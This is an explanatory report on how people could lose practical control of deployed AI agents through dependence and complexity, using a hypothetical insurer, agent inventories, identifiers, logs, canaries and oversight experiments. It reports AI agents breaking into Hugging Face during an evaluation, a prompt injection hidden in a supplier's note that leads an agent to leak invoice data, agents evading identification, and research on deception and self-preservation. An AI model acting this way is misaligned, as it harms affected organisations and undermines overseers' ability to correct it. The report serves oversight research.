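# How people could lose control of widely deployed AI agents through dependence and complexity

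## What control over deployed agents means and two ways to lose it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software or machines without a person choosing each step. Companies and governments use agents to write code, answer customers and process applications, and individuals use them to shop, make bookings and write messages. Most research on losing control of agents concerns an AI that works against the people in charge of it. People can also keep the formal right to overrule their agents but lose the practical ability to do so, because they have come to rely on the agents' work or can no longer understand it.

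A hypothetical home insurer uses AI agents to handle claims. The agents read each claim, request photographs, book a surveyor if one seems necessary, set the payout and send the money. For the first few months, an adjuster approves every payment. The adjusters rarely object, so the company moves to checking one claim in twenty and doesn't replace adjusters who leave. Repair firms start using their own agents to deal with the insurer's, and invoices begin to arrive in a format that only software reads. The finance department bases its monthly reserves on the agents' output.

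After a year, complaints about underpaid water damage reach the board, which wants people to decide those claims again. The few remaining adjusters cannot handle a tenth of the volume. Nobody has kept the manual procedure up to date, and the repair firms no longer send paperwork a person could use. The board can legally switch the agents off immediately, but the company would then stop paying claims it owes. No agent resisted, and each step saved money and looked reasonable when managers took it.

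### What makes a system an agent

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to draw a sharp line between agents and other software. They named four characteristics that raise a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without anyone specifying how.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between.
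- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

Chan and colleagues illustrate degrees of agency with a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the rest, so its user no longer needs to choose the papers, and no longer can. Chan and colleagues don't treat autonomy alone as agency. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they affect only the product they are making, so the paper calls them autonomous but doesn't call them agents.

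All four characteristics make oversight harder. When instructions are underspecified, an overseer (a person who checks, approves or corrects what agents do) can predict little about what will happen next. Direct impact removes the step at which someone would have noticed a mistake. Goal-directed agents focus heavily on whichever quantity their designers chose, so an insurer's agents that aim for a low cost per claim may achieve it by underpaying claimants. When agents plan over the long term, overseers need to inspect more than one decision because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a single decision probably will not reveal the reasons for a whole series. Agency comes in degrees, so a manager can reduce it without removing the agent. For example, restoring human approval for payments above a certain sum makes the agent's impact less direct and leaves the rest of the arrangement unchanged.

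Calling software an agent does not make it responsible for what it does, so the insurer still owes its customers the money. Chan and colleagues compare the case to negligent hiring, where the law can hold an employer liable for harm an employee causes.

### Control over deployment and control over effects

"Loss of control" has many conflicting definitions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, searched the AI literature for a definition that policymakers could use but found none. Authors disagreed about how capable an AI would have to be, whether people lose control or only oversight, and whether they could get it back. Stix and colleagues found no better answer in aviation, defence and nuclear safety, where the meaning also varies, often within one industry. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, attribute part of the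 problem to authors seldom establishing what control is, even when they discuss its loss at length.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour if it acts in unwanted ways. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly defines loss of control as losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025).

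Both definitions concern a system, whereas Chin and colleagues start from what people want. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, enough disruption can make people lose control of their food supply or the quality of a public service without any AI gaining control. They add that control is relative to who holds it and at what level. The insurer's board still sets the company's strategy after it has lost control of claims, and the firm that supplies the agents may be able to change their behaviour overnight with an update.

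Control over agents can mean control over their deployment or over the combined effects of their actions. Deployment covers where agents run, what they can reach and what they may do. Stix and colleagues concentrate on deployment, which they divide into deployment context (the use and its setting), affordances (the means of affecting the world that the setting offers) and permissions (the actions the system has authority to take). A company may have full control over deployment but very little over the combined effects. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Each landlord who used it presumably knew that the software was running and could have stopped using it, but none of them could see the nationwide rise in rents from their own accounts or reverse it by their own decision.

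Safety engineers have long dealt with systems that fail even when every component behaves exactly as its designers intended. Barrett and colleagues apply a method called STAMP, which describes an organisation as a set of control structures. In each structure, a controller acts on a process, receives information back, and tries to keep the process within set bounds. An accident is a failure to keep it within those bounds. So even if every agent passes inspection separately, people may not control what the agents do together.

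### Four conditions of control

Taken together, these definitions make control the ability of people to see what agents do, to judge it, and to change or stop it at a price they can bear. That ability has four conditions:

1. People know what the agents do: which ones are running, with what permissions, and what actions they have taken.
2. People can judge those actions, which takes competence, time and enough information to tell a good decision from a bad one.
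3. Someone has the authority to intervene, along with the technical means to change instructions, withdraw permissions or halt the work.
4. There is an affordable way to stop the agents, or at least the part of their work that has gone wrong.

The first three conditions follow the control loop that Chin and colleagues take from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. A controller has to sense, decide and intervene, and if one function fails, the loop fails. The fourth condition adds cost, as does the latest definition in the *International AI Safety Report*. In 2025 the report described lost control as a state with "no clear path to regaining control". Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a state in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible.

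People can depend on a system and still control it, as long as they can stop and correct it piece by piece. They still control the electricity grid, for example, even though no modern city could do without it. Engineers can tell when a line is faulty, and they can isolate, repair and reconnect it while the rest of the grid keeps running. The insurer has no such option for water damage claims, because it lacks the adjusters and the paperwork to take back even that one part of the work.

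### Active and passive loss

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising effective oversight although no system resists them. The report describes two ways this can happen. Organisations may delegate important decisions to systems whose output is too opaque, complex or fast for people to oversee it meaningfully or have reason to try. Or people may trust the systems so strongly that they stop checking, and nothing obliges them to continue. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny, supports the second possibility. Competition makes both more likely, because a company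 or government may delegate more than it would like in order to keep up with a rival.

The 2025 edition devoted the rest of its chapter to active loss and noted that passive loss had received particularly limited study. A footnote in the 2026 edition also limits its chapter to active loss. It describes passive loss as the result of broad adoption, in which over-reliance on AI for decisions or other important functions of society undermines human control. According to the footnote, a separate chapter on human autonomy partly covers similar scenarios.

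Other reviews have made the same choice. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to active loss, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which reflects the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. The studies used models from mid-2025 or earlier, which are already well behind current systems. The review did not cover passive loss or what Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, treats as delegated control, in which a system does what it believes people would approve of without waiting for a command. The insurer's claims desk fits that description fairly well. Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment from their taxonomy because of its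 uncertain nature.

So the best-organised evidence on loss of control is little help in judging how likely passive loss is. A finding that agents rarely deceive their operators would not reassure the insurer, whose agents never deceived anyone. The two kinds of loss also require different conditions. Bengio and colleagues list three factors that active loss would require: capabilities sufficient to undermine control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. Passive loss requires agents good enough that people hand over the work and stop checking it, even if the agents have neither the ability nor the inclination to evade oversight. Making agents more reliable and better aligned with their users' intentions should reduce the risk of active loss, but may well raise the risk of passive loss by giving people fewer reasons to check.

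One kind of loss can make the other more likely. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger might be a malfunction or misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. They expect occasional malfunctions even if researchers solve alignment. An organisation that has stopped watching its agents would be slower to notice either problem.

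### What complexity and dependence each take away

Complexity mainly weakens the first two conditions. Once agents act on the output of other agents, the record of any single agent explains less of what happened, and the overseer has to reconstruct a chain that may run through several companies. The problem is worse under what engineers call tight coupling, where the links are fast or direct enough that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Even an overseer who would have judged correctly then arrives too late. The overseer still has the authority to intervene but does not know when to use it.

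Dependence is the state in which an organisation or society can no longer do a task acceptably without agents. It weakens the fourth condition first, because stopping the agents becomes more disruptive as staff leave, procedures lapse and suppliers adapt to the new arrangement. The second condition tends to weaken next, because the people who could have judged the agents' decisions were often the people who used to make them. Managers still have the formal authority to halt the agents, but they will hesitate to use it if they know that doing so would halt the business. Overseers also have little reason to raise objections that would be too disruptive to act on.

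Each process can make the other worse. An organisation with fewer experts has fewer people to object when the system grows more complex, and a complex system is harder to hand back to people. But the two problems need different remedies. With better logs, the insurer would have discovered its underpayments months earlier, but it would still have been unable to settle the claims by hand. A reserve of trained adjusters could have settled them, though only once someone had noticed the underpayments.

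### Early versions of the idea

Long before AI agents were deployed, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, disputed the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he granted that people might in principle understand any machine they build. But he argued that understanding takes time, and that a fast machine may finish its task well before anyone has worked out what it was doing, so that human criticism comes too late to matter.

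Wiener compared the operator's position with locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles are sound but the patient falls over because the body sends no signal about its position. In his industrial example, which involves no malice and hardly any intelligence, a factory owner programs a plant for maximum productivity. A huge stock of unsalable bottles bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have switched the plant off on any day, but he met only the last two of the four conditions.

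*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an article in the magazine *Wired*, reprinted a passage about dependence on machines. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who revealed only on the next page that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called the crimes murderous and criminally insane, but admitted that he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

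According to the passage, people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, without knowingly handing over power and without the machines setting out to seize it. In time, the decisions needed to keep society running would become too complex for people to make intelligently, and by then people would depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". The fourth condition fails here, along with the second. The passage assumes machines that do everything better than people can, but the argument doesn't need that assumption, since the insurer's agents only had to be cheaper than adjusters at one task.

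Joy also took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis. Hillis was responding to a different scenario, Kurzweil's idea that humans would merge with robots, and said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. A passive loss of control could go unnoticed in the same way. Joy gave more attention to the danger of machines and organisms that copy themselves, and did not take the argument about dependence much further.

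A later version explains why things might go wrong even while every indicator looks good. In the online essay *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described failure in two parts, and rejected the picture of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. In the first part, which he called a slow-rolling catastrophe, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, and the things they care about but cannot easily measure lose out. In the second, training produces influence-seeking patterns of behaviour, which end in sudden breakdown. The parts correspond roughly to passive and active loss. The insurer fits the first, because its dashboard shows time and cost per claim every morning, while unfair treatment shows up only in complaints.

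*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questioned whether the essay's first part was likely enough to worry about and raised three objections, without claiming that any was decisive. The mechanism depends on the empirical premise that AI widens the gap between easily measured and hard-to-measure goals far more than human institutions already do. Gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that this slow failure could go so far that humanity loses influence over its own institutions, depends on further premises.

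### Who has the power afterwards

If people lose control of an important function, someone or something still makes the decisions. Chan and colleagues discuss this loss of control as collective disempowerment, in which a community becomes less able to decide together how to govern itself. They see two ways it could happen.

Power may diffuse away from all humans. A society could do this openly, for example by assigning tax policy to an AI system, or it could happen piecemeal, as separate groups delegate more central functions because agents are cheaper or more effective. The piecemeal route is a collective action problem, since the danger to everyone together may still be too small to concern any single party. Reversing it would be hard for reasons close to the first two conditions of control. Designers struggle to specify the right objective, a system that behaved well in training may act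 differently in a new setting, and a long series of connected decisions is hard to explain. Chan and colleagues add a reason from the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that people governed by a decision must be able to know why it was made. If they can't, their consent loses its moral force and the authority loses its legitimacy, even if the decision is good.

Power may also concentrate in a few hands. Chan and colleagues use Burrell and Fourcade's term "coding elite" for the software developers, technology executives, investors and professors who gain influence by controlling the algorithms that others rely on. More agentic systems would strengthen this group because large industrial laboratories have the computing power and data to increase a system's agency, and because such systems can do tasks that software previously could not, such as running a business. Kaczynski draws the same distinction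 in his passage, predicting that if humans do keep control of the machines, a tiny elite will hold it.

These two outcomes can coexist, because controlling which agents are deployed is different from controlling their effects. A handful of suppliers could decide which agents run in thousands of companies while nobody, including the suppliers, could control the agents' combined effects. Anyone who says that people control a system should therefore specify which people, and whether they control its deployment, its effects or both.

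Chan and colleagues anticipate these harms but do not measure how far they have gone. They also answer the charge of technological determinism, the view that AI will develop and reshape society whatever people choose. They insist that ceding decision-making power to such systems is not inevitable and would result from collective human decisions. At the insurer, those decisions were to check one claim in twenty, to leave the adjusters' posts empty and to accept invoices that no person could read. Each was made for reasons of budget or convenience, and nobody was responsible for asking how it would affect control over the agents.

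## Finding out where agents run and what they may do

People cannot direct, restrict or stop an agent they do not know about, so anyone judging whether an organisation controls its agents has to start with a list of them. The insurer's board at least knew that agents were handling its claims. For *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, Columbus (2026) interviewed Andrew Obadiaru, a former auditor who heads information security at the testing firm Cobalt. Obadiaru said he could audit what a person could do with a given level of access, but that an agent with the same access left too much unknown. He advises companies to identify their agents and map each one to its effective permissions before turning to tools that enforce rules on them.

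### What an inventory records

An inventory needs an entry for each agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools and memory. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, work at this level because copies of the same product can have different users and behave differently. An entry that reads "coding assistant, 400 licences" would not show which of the 400 copies can publish code to customers. For the agent that pays claims at the hypothetical insurer, an entry might look like this:

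| Field | Example entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of claims | Someone answers for the agent and keeps the entry current |
| Task | Pay approved home claims up to £5,000 | Reviewers can recognise work outside its remit |
| Permissions | Read claim files, send payments from one account | Managers know the most damage it could do |
| Systems it touches | Claims database, bank's payment interface | Engineers know where to look for errors and where to cut access |
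| Agents it calls | Surveyor-booking agent, repair firms' invoicing agents | Investigators can follow a mistake beyond the first agent |
| Who can stop it | Duty claims manager, by withdrawing bank access | Nobody has to search for the right person during an incident |

Permissions are probably the hardest field to fill in accurately. Many agents run under the login of whoever started them, so they can reach everything that person can, whether or not the task requires it. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, told the conference Columbus covered that an agent's scope should never exceed that of the person operating it. He wanted the surrounding infrastructure to enforce this limit, not the agent's own reasoning. Security teams normally grant the least access a job needs, but Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent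 Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, that when teams deploy an agent they may not be able to predict what access it will need.

Entries also go out of date. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes a registry that gives each agent a permanent identifier, which is cryptographically linked to the agent's model version and configuration and appears in every log entry. The insurer could then see that its supplier had changed the model underneath the claims agent, even if the agent's name and task stayed the same.

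### How widely people use agents and how freely they act

Nobody has a count of all the agents in use. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) cites the survey but warns that such figures are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. More recent data come mostly from software development. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code's users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The report analysed about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

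Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed study of how much freedom users give agents. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions. On the company's API, the interface customers use to build their own agents, they could examine only individual tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message), of which they sampled 998,481. Privacy rules prevented them from inspecting the underlying data, so Claude classified it.

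By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving every step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. That is plausible for software, where people can test the result before releasing it. The company also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Neither figure measures how well users checked the agent's work, and approval may provide little oversight if the user cannot judge the action.

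The median turn lasted around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it along with better models.

On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones, which are harder to follow. These are upper estimates, because Claude sometimes detected a person who was not there. Actions that appeared irreversible made up 0.8% of the sample, or about 8,000 actions.

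The study covers one supplier, Anthropic, up to early 2026, and nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering. Some calls probably came from tests, and customers may have reviewed actions later in ways Anthropic could not observe. Anthropic also cannot reliably tell which API requests belong to the same agent session. An organisation therefore cannot expect its model supplier to compile its inventory of agents.

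### What developers disclose

To complete an entry, an agent's owner needs to know how the agent identifies itself, what it records and how to stop it. Staufer and colleagues looked for this information on 30 prominent general-purpose agents available by the end of 2025. They collected 45 pieces of information on each from public documents, websites and demonstrations, had a second person review every entry, and gave developers four weeks to correct mistakes. Only four developers sent substantive comments.

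The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. 66% of this information was missing for enterprise agents, the sort the insurer would buy, compared with 44% for chat products. Only four agents had safety documentation for the agent itself rather than the model inside it. This distinction matters for products like HubSpot's Breeze, because the company supplies the platform and its customers configure the agents, so HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and the customers cannot inspect the model.

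Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others acted autonomously with no documented stop option. Some enterprise platforms only let a customer stop all of its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so stopping one faulty agent means stopping the others too. Twelve products offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reached their limit.

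Nearly all the agents relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. An inventory should therefore also record each agent's underlying model, since a single outage or faulty update could affect agents that otherwise seem unrelated.

The index describes what developers publish and includes no tests of how the agents behave. A missing entry may mean that a company has a safeguard but has not documented it publicly. The index also excludes specialised agents and those that companies build for internal use, so a custom claims agent would not appear in it.

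### Agents that inventories miss

Employees can adopt agents without permission. At the September 2026 keynote launching its discovery software, the security company CrowdStrike said that a large customer had approved 300 agents but found 18,000 on its computers after turning the software on. Columbus reports that CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 were unauthorised. They included popular coding tools, so many may have been copies of a few products. Muncaster (2026), in *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*, reports data from another security vendor, Reco, that cover AI tools of every kind, not just agents. Both vendors sell remedies for the problem they measured. Their figures suggest that official lists can be badly incomplete, but do not reliably show how incomplete a typical list is.

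Such agents are hard to spot because they often use an employee's identity, so a company database may record that the employee opened a file when the agent did. Discovery software looks for the agent on the computer where it runs, so it can miss one that an employee runs on a personal laptop.

Agents can also start other agents. A coding agent may split a job among several temporary copies of itself, each of which can malfunction. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) pointed out that stopping an agent might require stopping its sub-agents too, and that no methods existed for determining when an agent had created one. An inventory updated monthly will miss an agent that existed for four minutes, but it can record which agents may start others, how many, and with what permissions. Each sub-agent would then need an identifier linking it to its parent. NIST's draft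 leaves open whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task.

The third difficulty is that some agents have no central operator. OpenClaw, which attracted wide attention and concern in early 2026, is open-source software that turns a language model into an agent. Anyone can run it on a private computer, so no company has a full list of installations or can switch them all off. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may agree on common rules, or the agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A complete inventory is realistic in the first case and possible in the second if the organisations pool their records.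 In the third, an organisation can list its own agents but has to deal with others it knows nothing about.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues (2024) proposed three measures that would let people see more of what agents do. If the insurer's agent asked a bank to pay a claim, they would work as follows:

1. The request carries an agent identifier, which shows that an agent sent it and, if the designers choose, which one. An attached agent card can describe the model, the agent's tools and goals, and the people responsible for it. The bank may refuse requests that lack an identifier.
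2. Real-time monitoring checks the action as it happens. Software could hold any payment above a set amount until a person confirms it.
3. Activity logs record inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct events later. The insurer's logs would show how the agent reached its decision, and the bank's would show what it did with the account.

Monitoring works best for clear rules, such as spending limits, because the software has to recognise a problem immediately. It would probably miss the insurer's underpayments, since each payout might look reasonable by itself. Logs could reveal the pattern, but only if the company kept them long enough, perhaps even after it stopped using the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically and in detail, which in some respects makes them easier to inspect than human staff.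 But agents produce these records so quickly and in such volume that they are difficult to read.

For privately run agents, the 2024 paper suggests that cloud companies could look for unusually large deployments, and that banks and other services could require identifiers before granting access. An agent could get round such a requirement by using a website the way a person does. Six of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index already appear to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only seven have stable, published technical details that a website can use to verify them.

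### Shared infrastructure and what exists now

The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues extends these proposals to systems that many organisations would share. Identity binding would link an agent to a person or company accountable for it. Certificates would let others verify claims about an agent, such as how much autonomy it has. Separate channels for agent traffic would let a service suspend agents during an incident while still serving people. The paper also proposes incident reporting, ways to undo an agent's actions, and oversight layers that let someone intervene in an agent's work.

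Some of these measures help a single company straight away. The insurer could install an oversight layer or make payments reversible without waiting for anyone else, but an identifier is useful only if the bank recognises it. Certificates also require a reliable certifier. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often failed to carry out the checks it claimed to make, and one researcher found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than others.

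Existing products mainly serve organisations that want to manage their own agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists Microsoft Entra Agent ID and WSO2 Agent Manager, which manage agents' identities and access from creation to removal. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation released version 1.0 of A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. It includes its own agent cards, which one agent can read before giving work to another. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically so that websites can confirm where they came from. No other product in the 2025 index signed its requests. CrowdStrike has shown software that finds agents and registers their identities automatically.

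Common standards are further behind. NIST's February draft covers agents inside enterprises and leaves untrusted agents from outside for later. The draft drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). In October, NIST published a blog post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August that US government agencies had no unified system for establishing agents' identities. *AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covers a delegation from the moment a person grants authority to an agent until that authority ends.

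*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compared four public incident databases and found a related gap: three had no explicit field for how an agent's workings contributed to an incident, and the fourth covered this only partly. The new registry requires such fields.

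Outsiders still have no standard way to find out who is running an agent that harms them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but nothing in the attack traffic gave it a standard way to identify OpenAI. OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its evaluations, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

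One proposed way to trace an agent to the customer account running it is to use a canary, a distinctive piece of content planted where the agent will read it. For example, an authorised investigator might put an invented reference code in a support message. The agent passes the message to its language model, and the company hosting the model searches its logs for the code within a narrow time window. A match identifies the customer's account. If the operator filters out unusual text, the investigator can instead use a combination of features the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call. In tests on real agents, simple codes identified the right session almost every time when the operator was not trying to evade detection, and the combinations of features also withstood attempts to remove them.

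This method could trace an OpenClaw agent that uses a hosted model, but not one whose owner runs the model on a private machine, because no outside company holds a log.

### Privacy and surveillance

If agents handle people's work, purchases and correspondence, monitoring the agents amounts to monitoring the people. Chan and colleagues raised this objection to their own proposals in 2024, and warned that governments or companies could abuse the records. Agents may be easier to watch than people, because much of their activity passes through a few suppliers. The 2025 paper adds that less anonymity could deter whistleblowers, and that attackers could use identifiers to pick valuable targets. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, said customers wanted to see agents' prompts and the data the agents access. That information could show an employer much of what an employee is doing.

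Requiring identifiers could also concentrate power. If banks and shops accepted agents only from certified suppliers, users might have to choose one of them even if it logged too much or worked badly in their language.

Proposals for monitoring and identifying agents include several ways to protect privacy and limit suppliers' control. Real-time monitoring does not require stored logs. Where logs are necessary, regulators can often work with aggregated or anonymised data, and an independent adjudicator can decide whether they may see a named person's records. A trusted intermediary could hold the identities of agents' owners and release them only when there is a legitimate need. Governments could limit the rules to businesses above a certain size or to dangerous activities, and leave personal use alone. To prevent a few suppliers from controlling access, open-source tools could let people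 add identifiers to agents they run themselves. Chocron and colleagues argue that canaries avoid constant exposure because an agent's owner stays anonymous until an authorised investigator makes a request.

These replies are more convincing for a company's own agents than for agents in private life. The insurer can log every payment its agents make without learning anything about its employees' personal affairs. A national system would depend on the intermediary and the adjudicator resisting government pressure, and none of the technical measures can guarantee that they would.

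Privacy and tracing also conflict over how long suppliers keep records. A canary search works only while the model supplier still has its logs, but some suppliers promise business customers that they will keep no logs or delete them quickly. When the 2024 paper appeared, Google's promise allowed it to keep them for up to 72 hours. The insurer learned about its underpayments after a year, so it would have needed its own logs to find out how its agents had set those payouts.

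## Checking whether people can still judge what agents do

Complete logs would have let the insurer's managers look up every payout their agents had set, but the managers would still have needed someone who could read a claim file and tell that the payout was too low. That ability is the second condition of control, and an organisation can lose it while its overseers stay in their posts and keep approving the agents' decisions.

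### Why automation leaves people the hardest work

Bainbridge (1983) explained how this happens in *Ironies of Automation*, drawing mainly on automated industrial plants. Designers who consider human operators unreliable automate every task they can. The operators keep the tasks the designers could not automate, and also have to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. An operator who has spent years watching a plant run itself may be a beginner again, and handling a fault usually takes more skill than normal running. Classroom training is a poor substitute for practice, since people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. The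 insurer's remaining adjusters likewise learned to judge claims by settling them, but recruits hired to supervise agents will never have settled any.

Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display attentively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company automated a decision because a computer makes it better and faster than a person, no person can check each result as it comes out. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

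People who oversee AI agents can fail in three ways. They may have too many decisions to read, they may read a decision but accept it too easily (automation bias), or they may examine it carefully but no longer know enough to see what is wrong. A manager needs to know which of these is happening, because hiring more reviewers will not help if none of them can recognise a bad decision.

### More decisions than anyone can review

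Suppose a company runs 500 agents, and each takes 40 consequential actions a day, such as sending a payment or deleting a record, for a total of 20,000. An overseer who spends 30 seconds on each action can review 960 in eight hours without a break, or 4.8% of the total. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the agents take 20 harmful actions a day, and an overseer who reviews a random selection will see about one of them. Reviewing everything would take 21 overseers. Each would see roughly one harmful action among 960 a day, and Bainbridge thought people could not sustain that sort of monitoring.

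The overseer sees far more of the harmful actions if the company selects the riskiest actions for review. Suppose software ranks actions by risk, using signs such as a large amount or an unfamiliar recipient, and the 800 riskiest include 16 of the 20 harmful ones. The overseer can read all 800 in under seven hours and would see 16 harmful actions instead of one.

Nobody reviews the other four or knows they exist. To find out what the ranking misses, the overseer could spend the remaining 80 minutes reviewing 160 actions drawn at random from the 19,200 that the software did not select. On average this would turn up one missed harmful action every 30 days. That is slow, but without such a sample the company would have little idea how good its ranking is.

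A simpler rule is to review only irreversible actions. At the rate in Anthropic's study, about 160 of the 20,000 actions would appear irreversible. The review has to happen before the action because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, an agent that asks after taking an irreversible step is only notifying someone. The rule would also miss the insurer's underpayments, which are easy to correct once someone notices them.

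Thirty seconds is realistic for a simple request. In an experiment on approval prompts described below, median times ranged from 16 to 39 seconds. Complex work takes far longer. In a study of people supervising a coding agent, those who found a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task. At that pace, an overseer would supervise about 44 tasks a day.

### Approving without judging

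When agents ask for approval frequently, people stop reading the requests. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only three of 16 agent users read the prompts carefully, and that 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often approval fails.

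Repeated approval is weak evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may approve agents' actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. The finding that experienced users more often let agents act without approval is also weak evidence of trust, for the same reason.

Two experiments from late 2026 measured how well people judge what agents do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and permitted the tool, so nothing in the request reveals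 the problem.

Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four displays. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
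| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the sample was too small to be sure. After statistical adjustment, people who saw the evidence organised this way gave 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than those who saw it without that organisation, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. People using either display approved seven of 30 cases in which a violation depended on several linked steps.

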